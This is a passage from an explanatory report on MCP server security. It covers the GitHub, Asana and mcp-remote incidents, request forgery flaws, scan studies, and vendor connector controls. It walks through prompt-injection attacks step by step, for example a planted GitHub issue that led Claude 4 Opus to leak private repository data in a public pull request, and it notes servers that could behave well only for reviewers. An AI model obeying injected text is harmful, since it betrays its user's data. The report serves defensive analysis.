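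The maintainers also changed how a server requests input from the user during a call. The server used to need an open connection for this. Now it returns the question as its result, and the client repeats the original call with the user's answer. Supabase, a database company whose server already ran without sessions, expects to use this to have users confirm queries that would delete data. The change gives developers another way to add a permission prompt, but it doesn't protect users from dishonest developers, who can leave the prompt out.

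If a server needs to keep data between calls, it can give the model a *handle*. For example, a tool called `create_draft` could return `draft-1042`, which the model later passes to `send_draft`. The maintainers found this works better than a hidden session, because the handle is visible to the model, which can use it with several tools.

Zavodchik and colleagues at the security company Akamai agree that removing sessions ends the theft of session IDs, but they warn that it is now up to server developers to protect handles. If the mail server numbers its drafts in order and doesn't check who owns them, another user could ask it to send `draft-1043`. The specification tells developers to verify such values but doesn't prescribe a method. Akamai sells protection for web interfaces, so it benefits if companies worry about this flaw, but the flaw is real and common in ordinary web applications.

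Kale (2026), who builds agent systems for companies, is more alarmed. In the VentureBeat article *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale argues that a handle is just text in the conversation, so a prompt injection could reveal one to an attacker or insert the attacker's own. Kale considers such a handle a valid credential.

That is true only if the server treats a handle as proof of permission. On a server with OAuth, every request also carries the user's token, so the server can record who created each draft and refuse requests from anyone else. This check stops guessed and stolen handles from working, and also stops an attacker's own handle from working in the user's conversation. It doesn't take much code, but the developer has to remember to add it to every tool that accepts a handle. A server without authorization can't make the check because it can't identify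 the caller.

The new request headers have a similar weakness. Each request now repeats the name of its tool in a header, so that a company's gateway can block `send_email` without reading the body. Zavodchik and colleagues point out that a malicious client could write `read_email` in the header and `send_email` in the body. The gateway would let the request through, and a server that didn't compare the two would send the email. The specification defines an error that servers can use to reject mismatched requests, but the company may not control the server's code.

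## Honest servers that exposed data: GitHub, Asana and mcp-remote in 2025

Three other incidents in 2025 involved software whose developers meant no harm, unlike the developer of postmark-mcp, who set out to copy other people's email. GitHub's server gave a misled model access to private code, a bug in Asana's server could show one customer's data to another, and a program called mcp-remote let hostile servers run commands on the user's computer.

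The Asana and mcp-remote failures were of an old kind, since they could also have happened if an ordinary program had sent the requests instead of a language model. The GitHub attack was a newer kind of failure because it works only if a model reads a stranger's text and acts on it.

### GitHub, May 2025: a public issue and a broad token

GitHub's official MCP server lets an assistant read and change the code repositories in a user's account. Some of these may be public and others private. On a public repository, anyone can file an *issue*, which is a bug report or comment. On May 26, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) described how an issue could lead an assistant to publish private data:

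1. The attacker files an issue on the user's public repository. Its text is meant for the model and asks for details about the author from all of the author's repositories.
2. The user asks Claude Desktop to look at the open issues.
3. The model requests the issues through the GitHub server and receives the attacker's text along with the rest.
4. The model follows the attacker's instructions and reads the user's private repositories with the same access token.
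5. The model opens a pull request on the public repository that contains what it found, and anyone can read it.

The researchers carried this out with demonstration repositories, and the public one contained a small Pacman game. Claude 4 Opus, a very recent model at the time, published the names of private repositories, the fictional owner's salary and their plan to move to South America. Models from 2026 resist such instructions much better, but not reliably.

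The server returned the issues and private files that the model requested, and its code was not at fault. The heise online article *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works on the user's account, so the agent can reach whatever the user can. The agent was a confused deputy that presented a valid token to GitHub.

Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by patching the server, which slightly overstates the case. The server could, for example, leave out issues from people with no role in the project, but then the assistant would miss most of the bug reports it was supposed to read.

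In a short commentary also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison called the combination behind this attack the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

A narrower token would have removed the agent's access to private data. GitHub offers tokens limited to a single repository, as one reader pointed out in the online discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*. If the agent had used a token for only the Pacman repository, GitHub would have refused the requests in step 4, whatever the model had read. The attacker could still have caused unwanted changes to the Pacman game.

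The drawback is inconvenience, because a developer with twenty repositories would need twenty tokens or would have to keep changing one token's permissions. Some tasks also need access to a public and a private repository at once, and a token that covers both makes the attack possible again.

Invariant Labs proposed a rule, enforced by its own software outside the model, that limits an agent to one repository per session. The user can then keep a broad token. After the agent has read issues from the Pacman repository, the software blocks any call that names a different one. This is more convenient than changing tokens, but the rule has to cover every tool that can reach a repository, including any search tool that doesn't take a repository name as an argument.

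Claude Desktop also asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so someone who had asked about issues in a Pacman game could have noticed a request to read a private repository. But the researchers observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls.

The same pattern appeared weeks later in the remote MCP server of Atlassian, which makes software for project management and customer support. Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, summarized a demonstration in which an outsider submits a support ticket with hidden instructions and an employee has an assistant work on it. The assistant acts with the employee's access and can copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. A narrow token helps less here, because support staff need to read strangers' tickets and reply to them. It could still keep the assistant away from projects unrelated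 to support.

### Asana, June 2025: another customer's data

Asana makes software that companies use to plan projects and assign tasks. On May 1, 2025, it released a remote MCP server so that users could ask an AI assistant about their work. On June 4, it discovered that the server could show users data from other organizations. Asana took the server offline and fixed the code, according to a timeline by the security company UpGuard. It notified customers on June 16, and the server was back online on June 17, according to Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025).

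The bug seems to have been in the first release, so it was live for about five weeks. Customers learned about it twelve days later.

Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers, according to Nudge Security. The number of actual leaks is probably lower, since Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the server. It asked them to check their logs and any text their AI tools had generated, and to report any data that wasn't theirs. The data at risk included task details, comments, information about projects and teams, and uploaded files.

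Asana attributed the incident to a bug in its own code, not a break-in. Jessica Lyons of The Register noted that Asana's incident report gave no details of the error. A remote server typically runs the same code for many customers, so after checking a user's token, it must restrict every lookup to that user's organization. A developer might forget this restriction in one database query, or store an answer for reuse without recording whom it was for. Either mistake could have the effect Asana described.

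Tokens with the right audience don't prevent this, because the user is entitled to use the server, and a permission prompt doesn't either, because the user's question is harmless. According to Nudge Security, the data exposed at Asana was limited to what the MCP user had permission to see, so an employee with access to two projects put less at risk than an administrator.

Customers had good reason to trust this server, because the official publisher ran it. A user who had learned to avoid impostors such as postmark-mcp would have chosen it. But an honest publisher's developers may still fail to test a new server properly.

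Any program that called the server could have received the wrong data, with or without a language model, but a model may have made the leak harder to notice. A user would probably spot another company's project at once on a web page, but might miss a few of its tasks blended into an assistant's summary. Copies of the data may also remain in other companies' chat histories, which Asana can't search.

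### mcp-remote, July 2025: a sign-in address that ran commands

When the first remote servers appeared, most AI applications could connect only to local ones. The open-source program mcp-remote let these applications use remote servers. It runs on the user's computer like a local server and forwards messages to the remote one over HTTP. Cloudflare, Auth0 and Hugging Face recommended it in their guides.

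On July 9, 2025, JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* disclosed CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote's OAuth sign-in. mcp-remote took the address of the sign-in page from the remote server and passed it to the operating system to open in a browser, without checking that it was an ordinary web address. A hostile server could therefore send text that Windows would run as a command.

JFrog could run any command on Windows, but on macOS and Linux it could only start programs, with limited control over what they did. The attack happened as soon as mcp-remote connected, before the user had signed in or any model had requested a tool. The user only had to add the server's address to the configuration file and restart the application.

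JFrog described two ways this could happen. The user might connect to a malicious server or one that an attacker had taken over. Or the user might connect to an honest server without encryption, and someone on the same local network could replace its reply. HTTPS prevents the second attack but not the first.

The vulnerability scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity and affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. People had downloaded the program more than 437,000 times, according to RedGem's *Critical mcp-remote Vulnerability Enables Remote Code Execution, Impacting 437,000+ Downloads* (2025). As with postmark-mcp, downloads are a poor measure of users, and the flaw endangered only those who connected to a hostile server or had their connection intercepted. The official record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed no known exploitation on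 the day of disclosure.

Glen Maddern, mcp-remote's main maintainer, fixed the flaw in version 0.1.16. JFrog's example configuration starts mcp-remote through `npx` without a version number, so some users may have received the fix the next time they restarted it. Users who had pinned a version to protect themselves from malicious updates had to change it by hand to get the fix.

By the time of the disclosure, Cursor, Windsurf and the paid version of Claude Desktop could connect to remote servers directly, so fewer people needed the bridge. But these clients also receive a sign-in address from the server and have to check it themselves.

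### Old faults that a prompt can reach

PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* describes an MCP server as a web API that accepts requests from any client and can have the same vulnerabilities as any other API. Guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) compares MCP to early web protocols, whose flexible and underspecified design left developers unsure how to use them safely. But a language model gives attackers another way to reach these API vulnerabilities, because text in a web page or document can influence the arguments of a tool call even if the attacker can't contact the server.

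Anthropic published a server for Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, as a model for other developers. Techzine's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's Git MCP server* describes three flaws that the security startup Cyata found in the server. One tool could create a repository anywhere on the computer, another passed unchecked text to Git's command line, and the check on permitted folders could fail. These are familiar programming errors, but an attacker could exploit them just by placing instructions in a README file that the assistant would read.

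The flaws were most dangerous when an agent also had the Filesystem Server, because an attacker could then get the agent to run commands on the computer. Cyata reported the flaws in June 2025, and Anthropic released fixes in December, removing one of the tools. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reported no evidence of attacks.

In SD Times' *JFrog finds MCP-related vulnerability, highlighting need for stronger focus on security*, Gaetan Ferry, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, recommended separate installations for sensitive data and untrusted data as a precaution against such combinations. The GitHub attack would also fail if the agent that read public issues had no access to private repositories.

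#### The request forgery flaws reported in October 2026

*Server-side request forgery* is another old fault. An MCP server that fetches web pages may be able to reach internal systems that outsiders can't, such as a company's administration pages. Bishop Fox explains that if the server doesn't check the addresses it receives, a caller can use it to read those pages.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed this type of flaw. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all five. The flaws were in separate servers whose developers had made a similar mistake, not in shared code.

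Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases cleaned up the path that a caller supplied but then followed redirects without checking where they led. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.0 in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and says that either an attacker or a "malicious data-driven prompt" could supply the path. Google added lists of permitted and blocked address ranges.

JPMorgan's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against a list of permitted domains, and the other fetched any address. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the bank's changes seem to have introduced the flaw. According to Mohiuddin, five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had open findings in October.

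In May 2026, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that unrelated teams would keep making the same mistake. The five fixes are consistent with that prediction, but they can't show how common the mistake is, because Mohiuddin was looking for it.

Mohiuddin also described *protocol pivoting* attacks, in which one agent passes malicious instructions to another that trusts it. In *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers this essentially a form of prompt injection. That seems right about how the instructions spread, but the request forgery is still an ordinary fault that a developer can fix without making any model more resistant to prompt injection.

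The four controls would have affected the cases very differently:

| Case | Needs a model? | Schema typing | Scopes | Server trust | Permission prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Yes | No help, since a private repository's name is valid input | A token for one repository prevents the leak | No help, since the server worked as promised | Help if the user reads each call |
| Asana | No | No help | Limited what each user put at risk | Gave false reassurance | No help |
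| mcp-remote | No | No help, since there was no tool call | No help, since the attack came before sign-in | Connecting only to known servers over HTTPS lowers the risk | No help |
| Request forgery | No, but a prompt can trigger it | Helps if it lists permitted hosts, though a redirect can get around the list | Little help, since the server uses its own network access | Depends on how well the publisher tests the code | Show the requested address, but not a later redirect |

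### How common vulnerabilities are

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) made the first large study of open-source MCP servers, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*. They collected 1,899 servers, 343 from Anthropic's list and the rest from a GitHub search, then dropped every project with fewer than ten stars, which left 583. They scanned these with SonarQube, a general tool that checks source code against known error patterns.

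SonarQube found vulnerabilities in 42 servers, or 7.2%. The most common kind was a password or key in the published code, found in 3.6% of servers. The researchers found credentials for OpenAI, Gemini, Google Cloud and GitHub that appeared to work. All the affected servers were community projects or came from the GitHub search, and none was on the list of official integrations.

The researchers also checked for tool poisoning with a specialized scanner, mcp-scan. This required installing and configuring each server, so they drew a random sample of 83 and completed 73 scans. The scanner flagged four servers, or 5.5%. With such a small sample, the true share it would flag could easily be anywhere from 2% to 13%. The paper's abstract gives the 7.2% and the 5.5% right after saying that 1,899 servers were studied, so a reader could easily think that both tools had scanned all of them.

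A scan that finds no flaws is weak evidence that a server is safe. Akamai later found serious flaws in MCP servers for the databases Apache Doris and Apache Pinot and for Alibaba's database service. The flaws included unchecked database queries and missing authentication, and the one in the Pinot server had the maximum severity score of 10.

A positive result can be just as misleading. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes an AI agent that examined about 19,000 servers and flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent removed obvious hallucinations, which left just over 15,000. An agent based on a different model then checked a random 2,287 of these and accepted only 438 (19%), which people still had to check. By contrast, Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026) reports that a project called VIPER-MCP searched about 40,000 repositories and produced 67 entries in the public vulnerability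 catalog. That number surely undercounts the flaws, since many never get an entry.

*My Credentials, Please* (October 2026) flagged 2,818 of 4,292 local servers (66%) for potential vulnerabilities. The study distinguishes these flags from flaws it confirmed by running the tools.

#### A census with corrected rates

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covered all 21,643 servers in the official MCP Registry in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353. To measure how often the scanner was wrong, Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand, 42 for each type of fault, and found that only 56% were real.

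Kraishan corrected each rate by multiplying it by the share of checked findings that were real. For example, the scanner flagged 1.06% of servers for command injection, but only 7 of the 42 checked findings were real, so the corrected rate is 1.06% × 7/42, or 0.18%.

| Fault | Flagged | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without adequate protection | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Relies on other software without a fixed version | 2.96% | 2.75% |
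| Fetches addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Passes on the caller's token | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Careless handling of secrets | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Broader authority than necessary | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| Tool poisoning | 0% | – |

About 7.6% of the servers probably had at least one serious fault. This happens to be close to the figure from Hasan and colleagues, but the two studies looked for different things. The first row also can't be compared with Zhou and colleagues' finding that 40% of live remote servers had no authentication, because most servers in the registry don't list a remote address.

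Unprotected servers can be just as dangerous as poisoned tool descriptions. On the internet-facing servers that Padilla tested, 687 tool instances could run shell commands without access controls.

The scan found no tool poisoning, which suggests that crude poisoning is very rare. But the scanner looked for blunt instructions like those Invariant Labs had demonstrated, and would miss disguised ones. It also read only published code, which may differ from what a remote server runs.

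Published rates for request forgery differ widely. The security company BlueRock analyzed over 7,000 servers and reported that 36.7% were exposed, but CloudTweaks (2026) cautions that this figure covers one pattern in one collection of servers, not the whole industry. Kraishan's corrected figure of 0.95% deserves more weight because Kraishan measured the scanner's errors, although one person did all the checking and the scanner may have missed some unsafe code. Google and JPMorgan fixed real flaws of this kind, but those cases don't show that a third of all servers have one.

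The median server in the census had one star on GitHub, so the census's rates mostly describe obscure projects. The scanner flagged 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers for a serious fault, compared with 11.1% of all servers, so popularity was a weak guide to safety.

Kraishan's most worrying result for server trust is that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry. Most were probably routine moves to a new hosting company. But the registry doesn't show whether a move was a takeover, and MCP doesn't notify clients that already have the server installed. Kraishan recommends that clients record each server's original host and ask the user before connecting to a new one.

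## Connectors hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic: the vendor regains a place in the middle

In 2023, OpenAI stood between ChatGPT's users and the developers of plugins. Local MCP servers had no such intermediary, because the host started a program on the user's computer and that program contacted the mail provider directly. For remote servers, OpenAI and Anthropic send their chat products' calls through their own clouds, though the user's computer could have called the servers directly. A link to a remote server that the AI vendor manages this way is called a *connector*. OpenAI has since renamed its connectors "apps".

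### The path of a call

Suppose a user connects a remote mail server to ChatGPT and later asks for a reply to Anya.

1. The user signs in on the mail provider's page and approves the scopes. The browser returns with a code to an address that belongs to the AI vendor, and the vendor's cloud exchanges the code for tokens.
2. The vendor encrypts and stores the *refresh token*, a long-lasting credential for obtaining new access tokens.
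3. When the model emits a call to `send_email`, the vendor's software checks it against the account's settings and asks the user for approval if they require it.
4. The vendor's cloud obtains a short-lived access token, attaches it to the request and sends the request to the mail server.
5. The mail server sends the email and returns a result, which the vendor passes to the model.

According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), ChatGPT keeps the access token in memory for the length of the call, apart from brief caching, and never puts credentials into the model's input. An injected instruction therefore can't make the model reveal the token, although it could make the model reveal a key in Claude Desktop's configuration file. But the attacker may not need the token, because if the instruction gets the model to call `send_email`, the vendor's cloud will attach a valid token to that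 call too.

Claude's connectors take the same route. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* explains that the calls come from Anthropic's cloud even when the user is using Claude Desktop or a mobile app. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, instead connects directly from the user's computer, according to Anthropic.

One drawback is that the server has to accept connections from the internet, even if it sits in the same office as the user. A company can open its firewall only to the vendor's addresses. With ChatGPT, it can also set up a tunnel by running a small program inside its network. The program opens an outbound connection to OpenAI and passes requests to the server, so the server needs no public address.

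ChatGPT can also identify itself to a custom server with a certificate. Neither the certificate nor a list of permitted IP addresses identifies the user behind a call, so a mail server still needs OAuth to tell ChatGPT's users apart.

### What the vendor can do from there, and what it now holds

After postmark-mcp's developer deleted it from npm, the copies on users' computers kept running. If a listed app turns out to be malicious, OpenAI can disable it for everyone at once, remove it from the directory and notify the affected companies. OpenAI also blocks known malicious domains and monitors tool calls, including those to servers it hasn't reviewed.

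Companies on eligible plans can export logs of these calls. Each entry records the user, the app and either the request or the response. OpenAI aims to deliver 99% of entries within 30 minutes and keeps them for 30 days, so a company that wants a longer record must download them. OpenAI advises companies to check which apps the logs cover before relying on them. Such logs would have helped Asana's customers in June 2025, when they had to work out whether an assistant had received another company's data. They would not have revealed the blind copies that postmark-mcp sent, because the server added those after receiving the call.

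Because OpenAI sits in the middle, a company can also have it stop employees from connecting their work accounts to ChatGPT outside the company's own workspaces. If Alice opens her personal ChatGPT account and tries to connect an app as `alice@acme.com`, ChatGPT blocks the connection. The restriction works only for supported apps, including Gmail and Slack, and doesn't remove existing connections.

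When a user disconnects a server from Claude, Anthropic deletes its own copy of the tokens, which stops Claude's access. The tokens remain valid at the provider until they expire, so anyone who has already stolen a copy can still use it. A server may also hold separate credentials for services behind it, which the AI vendor can't delete. To be sure that all access has ended, the user also has to revoke it in the mail provider's settings.

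OpenAI and Anthropic hold refresh tokens for their users' mailboxes, files and code, so a breach at either company could expose many services at once. Large OpenAI customers can keep control of the master encryption keys, which lets them cut off access to their stored data. But they still have to trust OpenAI, because its servers must be able to use a token to make a call.

The vendor also handles the content of tool calls. Anthropic collects everything Claude sends in a call and everything the server returns. It trains models on consumers' data only if they opt in, and doesn't train on data from its Team and Enterprise plans. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that the company may train on information from apps if a personal account has the setting "Improve the model for everyone" turned on. By default, it doesn't train on such information from business customers.

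### From integrations to plugins, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic launched Claude's connectors in May 2025 as "integrations". Its *About Custom Integrations Using Remote MCP* describes a beta for the Max, Team and Enterprise plans in which users could enter the address of any remote server. There, Anthropic warned that it had not verified these services and that a developer might change a tool without telling anyone. Anthropic now offers custom connectors on all its plans, but free users can have only one.

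ChatGPT's developer mode followed in September 2025 and was available by September 11, when Johnson (2025) published a guide to it, *Integrate Your Auth0 Secured Remote MCP Server in ChatGPT Developer Mode*. Users on the Plus and Pro plans could connect their own remote servers, including ones with write actions. OpenAI called the mode "powerful but dangerous", and at launch ChatGPT asked for confirmation before every write action, as The Decoder reported.

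On December 15, 2025, OpenAI revised its security documentation to call all connectors "apps". Two days later, it began accepting apps from outside developers (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025) and opened a searchable directory of them. For the first time since the plugin store closed in 2024, ChatGPT users could choose third-party tools from a catalog in which OpenAI had promised to review each entry.

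The word "plugin" returned in March 2026, first for packages in the coding agent Codex. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces plugins for its Codex programming assistant* (2026) noted that Anthropic had released a similar feature for Claude Code about five months earlier. Since July 2026, ChatGPT's directory has listed plugins instead of apps. An app still connects ChatGPT to a service, and a plugin can combine several apps with other parts:

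| Part of a plugin | What it does | Where the vendor's cloud stands |
|---|---|---|
| App | Connects to a remote service, usually through an MCP server | Between the model and the service |
| Skill | Gives the model instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts | The skill has no access to outside accounts by itself |
| Local MCP server | Offers tools from the user's computer, in the desktop app only | Not between the server and the accounts it uses |
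| Hook | Runs a script at a fixed point, such as before a tool call | Not involved in what the script does; allowed only in plugins that users install by hand in Codex on the desktop |

Installing a plugin doesn't sign the user in to anything, so each app still needs its own authorization. A plugin's parts can do such different things that users can't judge the risk from the label "plugin". One plugin may contain a page of advice on writing weekly reports, and another may start a program with access to the user's files. OpenAI recommends that companies inspect the commands a plugin starts, the credentials it needs and where it sends data.

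### What a directory review covers

Before submitting a plugin to OpenAI's public directory, a developer must prove their identity or their connection to the business whose name they want to use. Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the developer then presses "Scan Tools", which copies the server's tool definitions into the submission. The developer also provides test requests with expected results and, if the server requires a sign-in, a demo account.

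Many of the rules in OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* would have excluded plugins from the 2023 store:

- A description must not tell the model to prefer one plugin over others or to use it more broadly than its purpose requires, as Expedia's did.
- A plugin must not collect passwords or keys, as ChatSSHPlug did.
- OpenAI doesn't approve plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to someone else's service. This rule, together with the identity check, would have been an obstacle for the developer of postmark-mcp.
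- Each operation must be a separate tool with its own definition. A server can't offer one general tool that looks up and runs operations the reviewers never saw.

The 2023 store also had sensible rules, but Iqbal and colleagues found published plugins that broke them. OpenAI now says that it "may perform" automated scans or manual reviews, so it is unclear how often a person looks at a submission. Reviewers also see the server only from outside, so its operator could recognize the demo account and make the server behave well for it, much as the Deadbugz server showed harmless descriptions until a client had made three calls.

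Anthropic's directory has similar requirements. Servers that require authentication must use OAuth, and their developers must supply a test account. Every tool must have an annotation marking it as read-only or potentially destructive. According to Anthropic, missing annotations were the most common problem and accounted for 30% of rejections. These omissions were probably due more to carelessness than malice, since a dishonest developer could have added a false annotation.

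### Definitions that wait and code that doesn't

A single review can't catch a rug pull. OpenAI's answer is *continuous review*. It regularly fetches the tool definitions of published servers, compares them with the approved versions and runs automated checks on whatever has changed. For the mail server, the rules would work like this:

| What the publisher does | What happens in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
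| Removes the tool `archive_email` | The tool disappears at the next scan |
| Adds the tool `find_contact` | Users get it once it passes the checks |
| Adds a `bcc` field to `send_email` | The old definition stays until the new one passes |
| Adds a hidden blind copy in the server's code | The change takes effect at once |
| Moves the server to a different hostname | The publisher has to submit a new plugin |

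The third and fourth rows are nearly the same change. But OpenAI stores the tool's definition and not the program behind it, so a publisher who openly offers blind copies has to wait for OpenAI's checks, while one who secretly copies every message doesn't. Continuous review would not have stopped the extra line in postmark-mcp. It would have been more useful against Deadbugz, whose new descriptions would have had to pass the checks before ChatGPT used them. That server could still have put the same instructions in a tool result, which reaches the model live.

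OpenAI gives no error rate for the automated checks. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner missed more than half of their attack scenarios. OpenAI's checks are probably much better, but a plausible false rule about email addresses is hard for any scanner to recognize. There has also been more text to check since May 2026, when ChatGPT began reading general instructions that a server supplies alongside its tool definitions, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. These instructions can cover how tools work together, which is useful to honest and dishonest developers alike.

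The hostname rule addresses a weakness Kraishan found in the MCP Registry, where a server can move to a different host and keep its name. In OpenAI's directory, such a move can't reach existing users as an ordinary update. The rule doesn't protect users if someone buys the company and keeps its domain.

### Custom connectors

Neither vendor vets the servers that users add by address. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* says that users no longer have to turn on developer mode first, but acknowledge a risk warning for each server they add. A warning shown for each server is probably more useful than one a user accepted months ago, though removing the developer mode step also makes adding a server easier.

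OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about who can use write actions on these servers. The guide to developer mode includes Plus and Pro accounts, while the help page limits Pro users to reading and reserves full access for business and education plans.

In company workspaces, an administrator has to publish a custom server before everyone can use it. ChatGPT then uses a "frozen" copy of the server's tool definitions for the whole company. Later changes don't apply until an administrator fetches them. On Enterprise and Edu plans, the administrator sees the changes side by side, with new tools switched off.

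A person at the company may therefore review changes to an unvetted server more closely than anyone at OpenAI reviews changes to a listed one. But that person has to understand the tool and gets little help noticing problems. For example, ChatGPT doesn't notify the administrator if the server has changed so much that calls fail.

Anthropic advises users of custom connectors to use only servers from organizations they trust, and to watch for unexpected changes in how tools behave. Claude usually labels such a connector "Custom". But if the server's address is on the same domain as a service in Anthropic's directory, the connector appears with that service's name and branding, although it uses the tools at whatever address the user or company entered. This is reasonable for a company's own workspace on an automation platform, but less so if the platform's customers can publish their own servers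 on its domain, because an unreviewed server could then look like the platform's official one.

### When ChatGPT asks for approval

In developer mode, ChatGPT treats a tool as read-only if the server marks it so with the `readOnlyHint` annotation. If the annotation is missing, ChatGPT treats the tool as a write and asks for confirmation by default. A server that wrongly marks a write tool as read-only can therefore suppress the prompt. For listed plugins, OpenAI's reviewers check that annotations match what the tools do, but for a custom server the user's only protection is OpenAI's general monitoring.

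In developer mode, a user can have ChatGPT remember an approval for the rest of the conversation. This is safer than the permanent "always allow" in GPT Actions, because ChatGPT prompts the user for approval again in a new conversation, but the same risk remains until the conversation ends.

ChatGPT's rules for apps have since become looser. In June 2026 OpenAI let users choose how often apps ask for confirmation, with "Allow low-risk actions" as the default. In a whitepaper from the same month, OpenAI still promises confirmation for every external write action, but its newer help pages say only that ChatGPT "may" ask, depending on the settings and the context. ChatGPT may refuse some especially risky actions without offering the user a choice.

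OpenAI now decides when to prompt users partly by its own assessment of risk, not just by whether an action reads or writes data. This makes sense, because reading someone's medical records might need a prompt, while adding a label to a message hardly needs one, even though it is a write. OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that may need further review, so the reply to Anya would probably still produce a prompt. But users can no longer predict this from a rule they can check themselves.

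The setting matters more now that tasks can start without the user. An eligible user can have ChatGPT run a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives. Anyone who knows the user's address can then start the task and supply text for the model to read. The task pauses at any action that requires approval until the user responds, but actions ChatGPT classifies as low-risk can proceed while the user is away.

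The user has to confirm each financial trade in a step that the financial provider controls. OpenAI doesn't rely on its own prompt for trades, and a permission saved in ChatGPT doesn't replace that step. Zapier protected its users in a similar way in 2023, after Rehberger's demonstration.

### Limits that administrators set

Workspace administrators can switch an app's read and write actions on or off, as a group or one by one where the app supports it. They also choose whether ChatGPT enables all actions the app adds later, only those that read, or none. If an administrator quickly selects both reading and writing, ChatGPT also selects the option to enable every future action, so that setting is worth checking.

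Switching off `send_email` would stop the stranger from getting a bank statement by email, but it would also stop every reply to Anya. For Enterprise customers, OpenAI offers a finer control called *parameter constraints*, which are rules for the values that the model may put into a call. One of OpenAI's examples limits the recipients of an email tool to an approved domain. If Anya and the user both work at `example.com`, the rule would have these effects:

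| Recipient in the call | Result |
|---|---|
| `anya@example.com` | Allowed |
| `collect@example.net`, from the stranger's instruction | Blocked |
| `andy@example.com`, chosen by mistake | Allowed |
| `anya@example.com.example.net` | Blocked only if the rule covers the end of the address |

The last address belongs to `example.net`, but a pattern that only checks for "@example.com" would accept it. The rule also has to cover any fields for copies and blind copies. If it does, ChatGPT blocks the stranger's call even if the email has completely misled the model. ChatGPT also gives the model the rule beforehand, so the model can explain the problem instead of attempting a call that will fail.

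A second example limits an email search to messages from approved senders. This rule acts earlier than the first, because it keeps the stranger's message from reaching the model through that tool. If the sender is an optional field, as in the `read_email` definition shown earlier, the rule must also reject searches that omit it. Both rules suit an assistant for internal mail, but they would make a customer service assistant nearly useless.

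OpenAI's third example uses the pattern `^openai\/.*` to limit a GitHub tool to the organization's own repositories, which keeps out issues from other organizations' projects. But a rule of this kind would have allowed every step of the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, because the public repository with the malicious issue and the private ones belonged to the same owner. To block that attack, the administrator would have to name individual repositories.

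Parameter constraints depend on an honest server. The mail server receives an approved recipient and can add another one, as postmark-mcp did.

### Claude's approvals and Research

Claude asks before it uses a connector's tool unless the user has chosen "Allow always" for that tool. Anthropic advises choosing this only for a server and tool that the user trusts "to run unsupervised". Users can also disable tools that a conversation doesn't need, which is safer than relying on the approval prompt.

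In Research mode, Claude searches hundreds of sources and can call connector tools without further approval. Anthropic tells users to disable any tools with write actions before they start. The May 2025 instructions already contained the same rule and advice.

The rule is practical, because few people would approve several hundred searches one at a time. But suppose a user forgets the advice and asks for research on a supplier with the mail server connected and `send_email` enabled. Claude reads the supplier's correspondence and a number of web pages, one of which contains an instruction to email the correspondence to an outside address. Claude may well recognize the attack, and Anthropic has protections that try to block it, but the user won't be asked to approve the email.

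ChatGPT's equivalent, deep research, can use custom servers only for reading. This is better than Anthropic's approach because it doesn't depend on the user's memory, but it doesn't make it safe to combine private mail with public web pages. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can use information from apps when it writes web searches, and Rehberger's demonstration showed that a request for information can carry private data out. A mode that reads from both needs protection for outgoing requests as well as for write actions.

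### One key for a whole team

In May 2025, Anthropic could assure companies that each employee signed in to a connector individually, so Claude could reach only what that employee was allowed to see. Now, if a server doesn't use OAuth, the company's owner can instead enter an API key or another fixed credential, which Claude sends with every request. Everyone who uses the connector then has that credential's access.

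This is harmless for a company handbook. But if an owner connects a document server with a key that can read every folder, an intern who asks Claude about salaries may get an answer from files that the intern's own account can't open. Claude is then a confused deputy, as a GPT with its builder's API key could be, even without an attacker. The document server's logs may show only the shared key. Anthropic advises using a key limited to what all members may access.

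ChatGPT added a similar feature on September 29, 2026. A team's owner can enable a shared connection so that teammates don't each have to connect an account. The connected account determines what the team's tasks can read and change. This is useful for a weekly report that should continue when an employee goes on leave, but the company should create a separate account with few permissions rather than share an employee's own.

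### How far the vendor's position helps

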